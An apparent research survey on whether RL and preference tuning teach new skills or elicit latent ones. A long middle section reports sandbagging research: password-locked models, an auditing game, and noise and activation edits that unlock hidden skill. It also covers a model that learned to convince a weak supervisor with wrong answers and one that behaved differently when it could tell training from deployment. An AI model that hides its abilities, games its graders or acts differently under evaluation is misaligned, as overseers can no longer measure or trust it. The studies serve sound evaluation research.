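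Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that the curves crossed for Qwen3-14B. After 200 steps of RLVR on mathematics, pass@1 was 2.1 points higher, but pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19. Verma calls the result decisive for his set-up and cancelled a longer training run because of it, but he also says that 30 problems are too few for a tight estimate and that other recipes might expand what a model can do. None of the ten problems the earlier model had failed was solved after training, which is more telling than the fall in pass@64.

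Verma also found that the trained model's AIME score with long reasoning fell from 0.458 to 0.222. A 14-billion-parameter model trained through a small adapter, with its original weights frozen, scored 0.467. Some of the loss that people attribute to RLVR may therefore come from how the developer updates the weights.

### Which model counts as "before"?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and saved copies along the way. When they applied RLVR directly to these copies, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they applied SFT first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and the RLVR that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues suggest that after SFT on solutions to the same questions, a model has little left to discover.

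The starting point clearly matters, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues also applied RLVR to base models without SFT, and the base models still did better at large k. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts each team allowed. Bansal and colleagues went up to 32, and a base model that is behind at 32 can still be ahead at 256. Their models also started out far weaker, with far more room to improve than a finished Qwen model has. One early copy went from solving about 2% of GSM8K problems before RLVR to 18% after it.

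### More than making favourite answers more likely

People often describe reweighting as "sharpening", which suggests that training only makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) tested this version of the idea on Qwen3-4B-Base. RLVR had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To try to get the same gain without training, they sampled responses as if each one's probability were raised to the fourth power, so a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

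On the easier MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RLVR. On AIME it did no better overall than taking the model's top choice for each token. These results are evidence against the crude version of sharpening, but they are compatible with the reweighting formula. Raising probabilities to a power favors answers that were already likely, whether or not they are correct, while a reward can make a correct answer more likely even if the model seldom wrote it before.

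The same team then let the base model write the responses but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone gave 13.2% accuracy. The base model can evidently write most of a solution once it is steered. Using the base model's own top choice at the same places, after the same first word, reached only 14.7%, so the steering does matter.

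With 256 attempts, this mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Apparently, RLVR had made some solutions harder to reach, and the base model's more varied writing made them easier to reach again. The mixture runs two models at every step, so it uses more compute for the same number of attempts.

### Search agents

The strongest claims that reinforcement learning adds new abilities come from work on agents, which act over several steps and see the result of each. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an already post-trained model, to search document collections and answer questions from what it found. One version was trained to write biomedical reports. Because these are scored by how many expected facts they contain, Databricks used max@k, the best score among k attempts. Max@k rose at every k after each of three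 rounds of training, and the final model's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

Databricks takes this as evidence of new capability, but reweighting can produce the same pattern. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the correct answer's probability to 96%, and two attempts by the tuned model would then be more likely to include a correct answer than sixteen by the untuned one. Telling the two explanations apart would require sampling the untuned model far more than sixteen times.

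In a second KARL experiment, Databricks sorted questions by how many of 16 attempts succeeded. Of the questions with no successes, 37.2% had at least one after training, although Databricks had left such questions out of the training data. This shows that the improvement spread to harder questions. It is weaker evidence about whether the skill was new, because a model that succeeds on 17% of its attempts has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 16. The old model would probably have solved some of those questions if Databricks had run it again.

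Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used 64 attempts and a cleaner design. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RLVR on 200 questions, then tested it on three sets of 100 problems. The hardest search questions needed two steps in order. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first identify the director and then search for that person.

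| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Before | After RLVR | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in order | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions that needed searches done in sequence, the untuned model was slightly ahead with one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%, but fell behind from about four attempts on. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR made the model a little less reliable but added new capability.

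The net gain is only four questions. If training had no effect and six questions each changed in a random direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The mathematics row shows how much movement to expect by chance, since three problems changed in each direction even though the training included no mathematics. Because of that omission, the row doesn't confirm what Yue and colleagues found. It shows that practice at searching produced no net change in mathematics, but not what RLVR on mathematics would have done.

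The comparison with SFT is firmer. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions solved 73 questions in the hardest set. The RLVR model solved nine that this copy missed, and the copy solved only one that the RLVR model missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues argue that RLVR works by reweighting strategies the model already had. Both the untuned model and the RLVR model stopped benefiting from extra searches after two rounds, and RLVR mainly improved how the agent used the passages it found.

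### When old skills combine into a new one

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, controlled which facts were in their models' training data by using biographies of fictional people. Some questions required recalling a fact from training, others required reading a fact in a passage, and composite questions required both. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the two component skills by SFT, while another learned composite questions directly. Both then underwent reinforcement learning on composite questions with checkable answers.

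After reinforcement learning, the copy that had learned the components stayed clearly ahead of its earlier version even at 512 attempts. For the copy trained on composite questions, the earlier version caught up by 32 attempts. Copies with only one of the components improved little on new kinds of question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can build a new skill if the model already has the parts, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do. However, after SFT on the components alone, the model already answered 24% to 35% of composite questions correctly in one attempt. It could therefore sometimes combine the two skills before reinforcement learning, which extended this ability to questions on which the earlier model kept failing.

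A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves it 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, yet the model now solves about one in six attempts at a problem it would usually have failed 128 times in a row.

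Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial algebraic systems. They trained models by RLVR on single operations only, then gave them problems that chained two to five operations. Accuracy on the chains closely followed the product of the single-step accuracies, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Whether this is a new skill is then partly a matter of definition, because the models solved new problems while getting better at steps they could already do.

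### Where the test breaks down

On multiple-choice tests, success within k attempts means very little when k is large. A model that guesses blindly among four options succeeds at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. An untuned model that knew nothing about a subject would therefore score about as well as any tuned model, and we would wrongly conclude that it had latent knowledge. This error is much less likely on tasks with many possible answers, such as writing code that must pass hidden tests.

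Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 64 attempts the limit is about 4.6%. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as everything it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts, but almost no response has a probability of exactly zero, so nearly everything lies inside that boundary. A gap that persists at large k therefore shows only that the untuned model's success rate is low.

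A rare success may not be a usable skill. A high pass@k helps users only if they can tell which attempt is correct. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, but a person asking a chatbot about a drug interaction can't, and so can't rely on a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as reliably solvable only when the success rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. By that standard, training that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50% gives users something new, even if the model could already have produced every successful response.

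### What this implies for preference tuning

Few such measurements exist for preference tuning itself. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports pass@k on GSM8K and HumanEval for models trained with standard DPO and with a variant that adjusts how widely the model spreads its probability. The variant did better on GSM8K, and the two were nearly equal on HumanEval at large k. Because both models were tuned, the comparison doesn't show what the model could do before DPO. The two also differed in their best temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are. Standard DPO usually had its best pass@k at 0.5, while the variant did best at 1 for large k. Comparing a tuned and an untuned model at a single temperature could therefore favour one of them.

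With ten attempts allowed per HumanEval problem, Tülu 3 had similar scores before and after DPO. DPO evidently barely changed the range of programming problems the model could solve in ten attempts. Without single-attempt scores, though, we can't tell whether DPO made success on those problems more reliable, as we would expect from reweighting, or had no effect on programming.

Some of the RLVR evidence should carry over to preference tuning. Both methods can raise pass@1 by making existing answers more likely, and both can improve single steps enough for the model to solve longer problems. Preference tuning usually begins after SFT, the setting in which Bansal and colleagues saw pass@32 fall. RLHF and DPO also discourage large changes from the reference model, while RLVR developers often treat the KL penalty as optional.

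Applying the RLVR findings directly to preference tuning is risky for two reasons. First, a preference judge can rank two wrong answers, so preference tuning gets a signal even from problems where every attempt fails, though that signal may reward a better approach or only a better style. Second, DPO often trains on responses from other models, which can contain methods that the model being tuned would almost never produce, much like the teacher solutions that Cai and colleagues added. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, expanded the set of problems the model could solve, while RLVR did not. DPO on another model's responses could therefore add skill in a way that RLVR on a model's own attempts can't.

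Running the experiment on Tülu's MATH gain would require no new training. Researchers could sample the released models from before and after DPO a few hundred times per problem, extract all the answers with one fair method and check the reasoning behind the rarest successes. If the SFT model caught up within a few dozen attempts, the gain would look like reweighting. If it still lagged well behind after several hundred, DPO would have made some problems solvable in practice that the SFT model almost never got right.

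## What has research on deliberately hidden skill shown about recovering it?

When Tülu's MATH score rises after preference tuning, researchers can't directly check whether the SFT model already had the skill. Research on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability on an evaluation, avoids this problem by hiding a skill the model is known to have. Researchers train the model to do a task badly unless a trigger, such as a password, appears in the prompt. The model's score with the trigger shows how much skill there is to recover, so they can measure how much of it other elicitation methods recover.

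Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success as

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the trigger absent or present, whichever gives honest answers − locked score)

A recovery of 0 means the method changed nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Most of these experiments use SFT, reinforcement learning or direct edits to a model's internal activity, not preference tuning. They are relevant to preference tuning because they show what recovering a skill looks like when the skill is known to exist.

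### The first locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* and studied how much training it takes to undo the lock. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and answered like a much weaker model unless given the password. Soon afterwards, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that prompts can make language models underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning can hide chosen skills behind a password, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recount in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

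Greenblatt and colleagues say a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill. This definition of possessing a capability is narrower than latent skill, since it excludes abilities that light training can bring out but prompting can't.

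On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving MATH problems, SFT on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their best performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Anyone without the password could easily have mistaken that lower score for the models' limit.

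In one preference-tuning experiment, the locked model wrote two solutions to each of 1,100 problems, a scorer graded them, and the model was trained with DPO on the pairs whose grades differed. Twelve rounds of this recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and at criticising it, without any demonstrations. It worked less well on MATH, because the locked model seldom produced a good solution to reinforce. Preference pairs made from a model's own answers can therefore bring out skill it already has, at least when the labels track correctness. This may not hold if the labels reflect a judge's taste in style.

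A lock that fine-tuning adds to a finished model may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that learned to chain simple functions. Models locked from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering models' hidden skills. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skill, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

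### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic made the problem harder by not telling the auditors which models were hiding anything. One team prepared five models for the main game. It had made two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperform deliberately, and the other three were benign. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two once they were allowed to train the models.

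Recovering the skill was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. For each test, the researchers chose a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably got right and the model under test got wrong. They then trained the model on a single answer from Opus for up to 64 passes. The auditors ran out of time to do this for Oak on the relevant test, so the researchers did it after the game. The table covers the tests on which a planted model held back at least five points. InterCode CTF is a set of computer security puzzles that require the model to use software tools.

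| Model | Test | Locked | With password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | BBH | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Cedar | InterCode CTF | 31 | 58 | 59 |
| Cedar | GPQA Diamond | 37 | 45 | 54 |
| Cedar | Tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak | InterCode CTF | 28 | 41 | 64 |

Training on one demonstration restored at least the full password score every time. It also raised the scores of models with no hidden skill. The next table gives those rises in percentage points for the three benign models in the game and two ordinary Llama models. A dash marks a test the researchers left out for that model.

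| Model | BBH | BigCodeBench | InterCode CTF | GPQA Diamond | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | 0 | 2 | – | 10 | 70 |
| Maple | 0 | 0 | – | 5 | 54 |
| Yew | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Apart from tic-tac-toe, the benign rises range from 0 to 10 points and average just under five. All these figures are probably biased upwards, because the researchers tested each model at six points, starting before any training, and kept the version with the highest test score. A fall could never show up this way, and a few points of luck would count as a gain.

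Prompting was much less reliable. The auditors tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and appeals for careful reasoning. A later analysis found no significant difference between score gains on tests where a model was holding back and gains on tests where it wasn't. Some benign models did slightly better when told to do badly.

Training on a different task gave mixed results. One GPQA demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on InterCode CTF and by 41 on tic-tac-toe, but demonstrations from other tests did not improve Oak's score on InterCode CTF. A single programming example raised the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B's BBH score by about 10 points, as much as an example from BBH did.

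### What a jump after one example can mean

A jump in score after training on one worked answer suggests that most of the skill was already there, by the same reasoning as the superficial alignment hypothesis. With Cedar, the researchers could confirm this with the password. But the jump doesn't show why the skill hadn't appeared before, and the game includes several different reasons.

Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, more than the 8 points Cedar was withholding on the same test, although nobody had trained Baobab to hold anything back. Its default prompt had apparently not brought out its full ability. The auditors took the gain as a sign of sandbagging and kept misclassifying Baobab.

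The password raised Oak's InterCode CTF score by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by 36, or 277% of the password's gain. Some of the excess may have come from undoing damage done by the planting, since the original model scored 56, well above Oak's 41 with the password. Oak's main failing was that it labeled its tool calls wrongly, so the software couldn't read them, and the team that built it noted that a more permissive parser might close the gap. The planted weakness therefore lowered the score largely through the form of the output, and an outsider who saw only the scores could reasonably have attributed the jump to format fitting.

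Improvement from a small amount of data is good evidence of existing skill only if the data could not contain the answers to the test. The tic-tac-toe test does not meet this condition. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration, which also showed how to call the game's tools correctly. Just placing a winning game in Maple's prompt raised its success rate from 5% to 48%.

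An ordinary base model has not been trained to hide a skill, so when a little training raises its score sharply, Baobab is a closer comparison than Cedar. To decide whether preference tuning taught a skill or elicited it, it matters little whether the skill had been withheld or just never prompted well, because the model already had it in both cases. Correcting a wrong output format is different, because it may not improve the answers.

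### Recovering skill without teaching it

Any training leaves some doubt about whether it taught the model something, whereas random noise cannot teach a model mathematics. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) reports that adding noise to the weights of sandbagging models sometimes raised their scores, probably because the noise disrupted whatever was suppressing them. The noise brought out Mistral Large's full performance in a setting where the model underperformed without being told to.

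The method did less well on Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was holding back and 1.04 where it wasn't. Picking the best of many noisy runs would raise the ratio somewhat by luck, so it is hard to tell from ratios this close together whether a model is holding back.

Le and colleagues edit the model's internal activity more precisely. At a given layer, that activity is a list of numbers, h. They average it over questions that the model answers honestly and over questions that it answers while locked. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. The edit is

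h → h − (h · v)v + t v

where h · v is the current position along v and t is the average position when the model answers honestly. The edit removes the first and writes in the second. Because t is the same for every question, it can't pass along any answers.

In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, making this edit at a few selected layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on school science questions. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find v. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest one +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activity about 60% of the way between them, then rose steeply, which suggests that the skill was intact and that the lock worked somewhat like a switch.

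The edit also worked on locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Recovery was 99% and 94% for two Mistral models and 44% for a Gemma model. So, at least for multiple-choice questions, steering had failed earlier because of the type of steering used. But the method needs examples of the same model answering honestly, and there are none for an untuned base model if nobody has found a prompt that works.

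How well an edit recovers a hidden skill also depends on how the skill was hidden. Tan and colleagues made three models underperform by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal activity moves far from its usual pattern when the password is missing. An edit at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 of the 33 runs with the first three methods, but in none of the 15 with circuit breaking. The edit failed in those 15 runs even though the models still had the skill. All of them returned to full performance when the researchers fed in the internal record that a password leaves behind, and the record of a wrong password in the same format worked about as well.

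### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

The most capable models will have no stronger model to provide demonstrations. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd and colleagues therefore tried to recover hidden skill by having weaker models supply demonstrations and judge answers. This is closer to preference tuning than RLVR is, because the judge can be wrong.

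The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that the planted model was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and that the supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| SFT on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
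| SFT on a weak supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed to recover the hidden skill. Reward rose but accuracy did not, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on weak demonstrations first broke the model's habit of answering wrongly. The model then sometimes gave correct answers, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

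If preference tuning behaves the same way, how well it elicits skill depends heavily on the SFT before it and on whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues' DPO result fits this, since their scorer checked correctness and DPO did poorly where good solutions were rare. Tülu's preference tuning also came after SFT and used a judge much stronger than the model.

Recovery was less reliable when the planted model could tell training from deployment. With the weakest supervisor, it fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. There is no obvious reason to expect such a fall with ordinary latent skill, so this limit matters more for safety testing than for explaining benchmark gains.

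### How hard to try before calling a skill absent

Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does in a simple test and what it can do with better prompts, tools or training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that the choice of elicitation method affected results on some agent tasks much more than the choice of model version did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and state the test conditions.

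One standard for elicitation effort is to try as hard as likely attackers would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they justify their elicitation in this way. It gave one framework 50% on this point because the developer had listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as methods but had not shown that they would match attackers' efforts. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on the task being tested before measuring it. This resembles train-before-test, but the aim is to find one model's limit rather than to rank several models fairly.

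Effort alone doesn't tell an evaluator how much a failure means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that this depends on two rates. Call q₁ the chance that the procedure produces a success if the model has the skill, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model lacks it. By Bayes' rule, a failed attempt changes the odds that the model has the skill as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

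Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the skill and q₀ is zero. If the procedure works on 90% of models with the skill, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If it works on only 22% of them, a failure lowers it only to 44%. To estimate q₁, evaluators need to try the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the skill. The benign models provide a rough check on q₀, and the large tic-tac-toe gains show that it can be well above zero.

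Locked models are useful positive controls, but there are few of them. Taylor and colleagues recovered the full skill in both planted models of the main game, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. Greenblatt and colleagues' results make a rate that low unlikely for password locks.

Experiments with planted locks are weaker evidence about other kinds of hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues warn that a planted lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their locked models had practised giving strong answers whenever the password appeared, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. A base model that has only picked up some mathematics from its pretraining text has had no such practice, so bringing out its skill could take many more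 examples. If one demonstration failed to recover that skill, this would be weak evidence that preference tuning later taught the model something new.

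## When does a higher score mean that the model follows intentions better?

A password-locked model can do a task well but does it badly when an ordinary user asks. On one influential view, that makes the model misaligned, and removing the lock improves its alignment. The same reasoning applies when nobody has deliberately hidden the ability. If a base model can solve a word problem but gets it wrong under a plain prompt, preference tuning that elicits the solution also makes the model do more of what its user wants. Distinguishing elicitation from better intent-following therefore requires a more precise definition of following an intention.

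### Trying to do what people want

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, described the idea of intent alignment in 2018. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he called a system intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". This definition concerns motive, so an assistant that tries to help but gets the arithmetic wrong is aligned but not very capable. Teaching it arithmetic would make it more useful without making it more aligned.

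Benchmarks record behaviour, and it isn't clear that a language model has motives at all. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, acknowledge this problem. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, along with the pass@k estimator. They replaced the question about motive with a test of behaviour. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and

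(a) it is capable of outputting A instead, and

(b) it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" here includes latent skill. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or by editing the model directly, or if the model must be doing the task to succeed at another one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues present all this as sufficient conditions for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned.

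They applied the test to buggy code. For 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle mistake, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex then attempted 158 problems, each after three correct examples, three buggy examples or none. It wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex still wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of.

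The results after correct examples support condition (a). Chen, Tworek and colleagues did not test condition (b), but assumed that a little fine-tuning could teach Codex to recognise a request for correct code. Another possible explanation for the results is that the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that they made Codex unable to write good code. The researchers think this is unlikely because Codex learned from public code that contains many such bugs.

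Codex had no preference tuning. It was trained to continue text, and a likely continuation of buggy code also has bugs. Larger models are better at matching what came before, which may be why the gap in performance between prompts with correct examples and prompts with buggy ones grew with model size. Chen, Tworek and colleagues suggested RLHF as one remedy, with automated tests to help the human judges.

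### When elicitation is itself an alignment gain

Suppose an untuned model gets a GSM8K problem wrong under a plain prompt but solves it when told to work step by step. The user wanted the right answer, the model was capable of giving it, and the model could presumably learn to distinguish requests for right answers from requests for wrong ones. The model was therefore misaligned on that problem by the Codex criterion. If preference tuning gets the model to show its working and reach the right answer, it has made the model better aligned, even if it taught the model no mathematics. The gain is then both elicitation and better intent-following.

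Gains from formatting also count as better intent-following when the prompt asks for the format. For example, a prompt may ask for the final answer in a box, and a model that can write boxes may leave it out before tuning and include it afterward. If the prompt never mentions a box, the user has no such preference, and the extra points come from format fitting alone.

We can't use the criterion to decide whether a skill was latent or new, because applying it requires knowing that already. Light fine-tuning demonstrates capability only if it draws on what the model already has "rather than adding new capabilities". We first need experiments with small updates, repeated sampling and hidden skill to establish whether it does. If they show that tuning taught the model a method it lacked, condition (a) was not met before tuning, and the higher score is a gain in capability.

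Elicitation can also go against what developers want. For example, DPO made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak. The model may already have been able to write the harmful answers, but its developers wanted it to withhold them. The Codex criterion covers only the user's intentions, so a harmful answer to a harmful request would meet it. A broader definition of intent-following has to specify whose intentions take priority when users and developers disagree.

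Requests for a worse answer best distinguish the two readings. A programming teacher might ask for a function with an off-by-one error, to use as an exercise. Before tuning, a model might write correct code for 60% of ordinary requests and include the requested bug in 50% of the teacher's. If tuning raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to 25%, it has made correct code more likely whatever the user wants. If both figures rise to 80%, the model has become more responsive to the request. Benchmarks such as MATH and HumanEval would show the same gain in both cases because they contain only requests for correct answers. We also can't assume that models will succeed at giving worse answers on request, since some benign models in the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues did slightly better when told to do badly.

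### The alignment tax

If alignment means choosing among things a model can already do, training for it need not raise capability scores and might lower them. Researchers call such a drop an alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, but RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF updates greatly reduced these drops.

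OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that RLHF barely changed the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. This fits the view that RLHF mainly changes how a model behaves, not what it knows. But the prompts included worked examples, which would have shown the base model how to format its answers. Without those examples, RLHF might have raised the score considerably by teaching the model the answer format or drawing out skills it already had.

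Kim and colleagues found a much larger tax in 2026. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, on 43,835 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of human preferences.

| Score | What it measures | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Share of unseen preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability | 61.64 | 65.40 |
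| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 80.55 | 70.68 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 84.91 | 76.27 |
| MMLU | Academic multiple-choice questions | 68.78 | 66.22 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 83.62 | 81.57 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 66.46 | 62.80 |

The researchers computed the alignment score from the probabilities the model gave to stored responses in 2,354 pairs it hadn't trained on, so the model didn't write anything. Random guessing would score 50, and the gain of 3.76 points means that the model ranked about 89 more pairs the way the human judges did. The score can rise even if both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls more.

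Length affects the score as well, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 60-token response totals −60 and a 40-token response −40, so the shorter one scores higher regardless of its content. On the harmlessness half of the dataset, the same Llama model scored 45.25 before training, which is below chance. This does not necessarily mean that the model preferred harmful answers, since response length may have affected the result.

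Kim and colleagues class IFEval as a test of general capability, but it measures whether a model does what users ask more directly than their alignment score does. After this training, the model's IFEval score fell by almost ten points. The model agreed more often with the judges from 2022 about which stored response was better, but it was worse at carrying out explicit instructions. At least part of the capability loss that the paper reports as a trade-off for alignment was therefore a loss of intent-following.

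Tülu 3's IFEval score rose after DPO, but many of its preference pairs targeted the kinds of constraint in IFEval, whereas HH-RLHF consists of general conversations with an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also already been tuned extensively, and training on older responses could easily disturb that tuning. Whether the score rises or falls therefore seems to depend more on the preference data and the starting model than on preference tuning itself.

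Most of this loss was avoidable. Training on a random 5% of the pairs, about 2,200, achieved 84% of the full dataset's gain in alignment score, reaching 64.80. IFEval fell only to 80.20 and GSM8K to 83.17. A 5% subset that the researchers selected raised the alignment score further, to 66.25, with IFEval at 78.48 and GSM8K at 85.60. The full dataset affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differently. Its GSM8K score barely changed, from 84.08 to 83.85, while IFEval dropped from 76.37 to 70.38.

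Kim and colleagues chose pairs in part by how strongly the untuned model already favoured one response over the other, measured per token. They used this measure to divide the data into five equal groups, with extra weight on pairs where the model already favoured the preferred response, and trained a separate model on each group. Training on the group with the weakest prior preferences lowered average capability by 0.08 points and raised alignment by 3.33 points. Training on the group with the strongest lowered capability by 3.48 points and raised alignment by only 1.75. They argue that the model has little left to learn from pairs it already ranks correctly, while reversing a firm incorrect ranking requires a large, disruptive change.

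They also penalised pairs whose responses differed greatly in length. The quantity that DPO tries to increase can be split into two parts:

m = r̄ · (n₁ − n₂) + (r₁ − r₂) · n̄

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens, and n̄ is their average. r₁ and r₂ are the average changes in log-probability per token since training began, and r̄ is their average. The second part grows when the preferred response gains more per token than the rejected one. The first part can grow without any such difference, because if the preferred response is much longer, DPO can widen the gap just by making the tokens of both responses more likely. The model can then fit the pair without learning what made one response better.

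The selected subset's advantage may be smaller on other tests, because the team tuned its selection rule on held-out parts of the same benchmarks. The team also describes the losses as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skill, but didn't check whether a better prompt or a few examples could bring the skill back. If either could, the tuned model would still be able to solve the problems its users wanted solved, and its lower GSM8K score would be a sign of misalignment by the Codex criterion.

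### Better choices with slightly less skill

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a large improvement on an alignment test alongside a small loss of capability. Their main intervention was in pretraining rather than preference tuning. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations.

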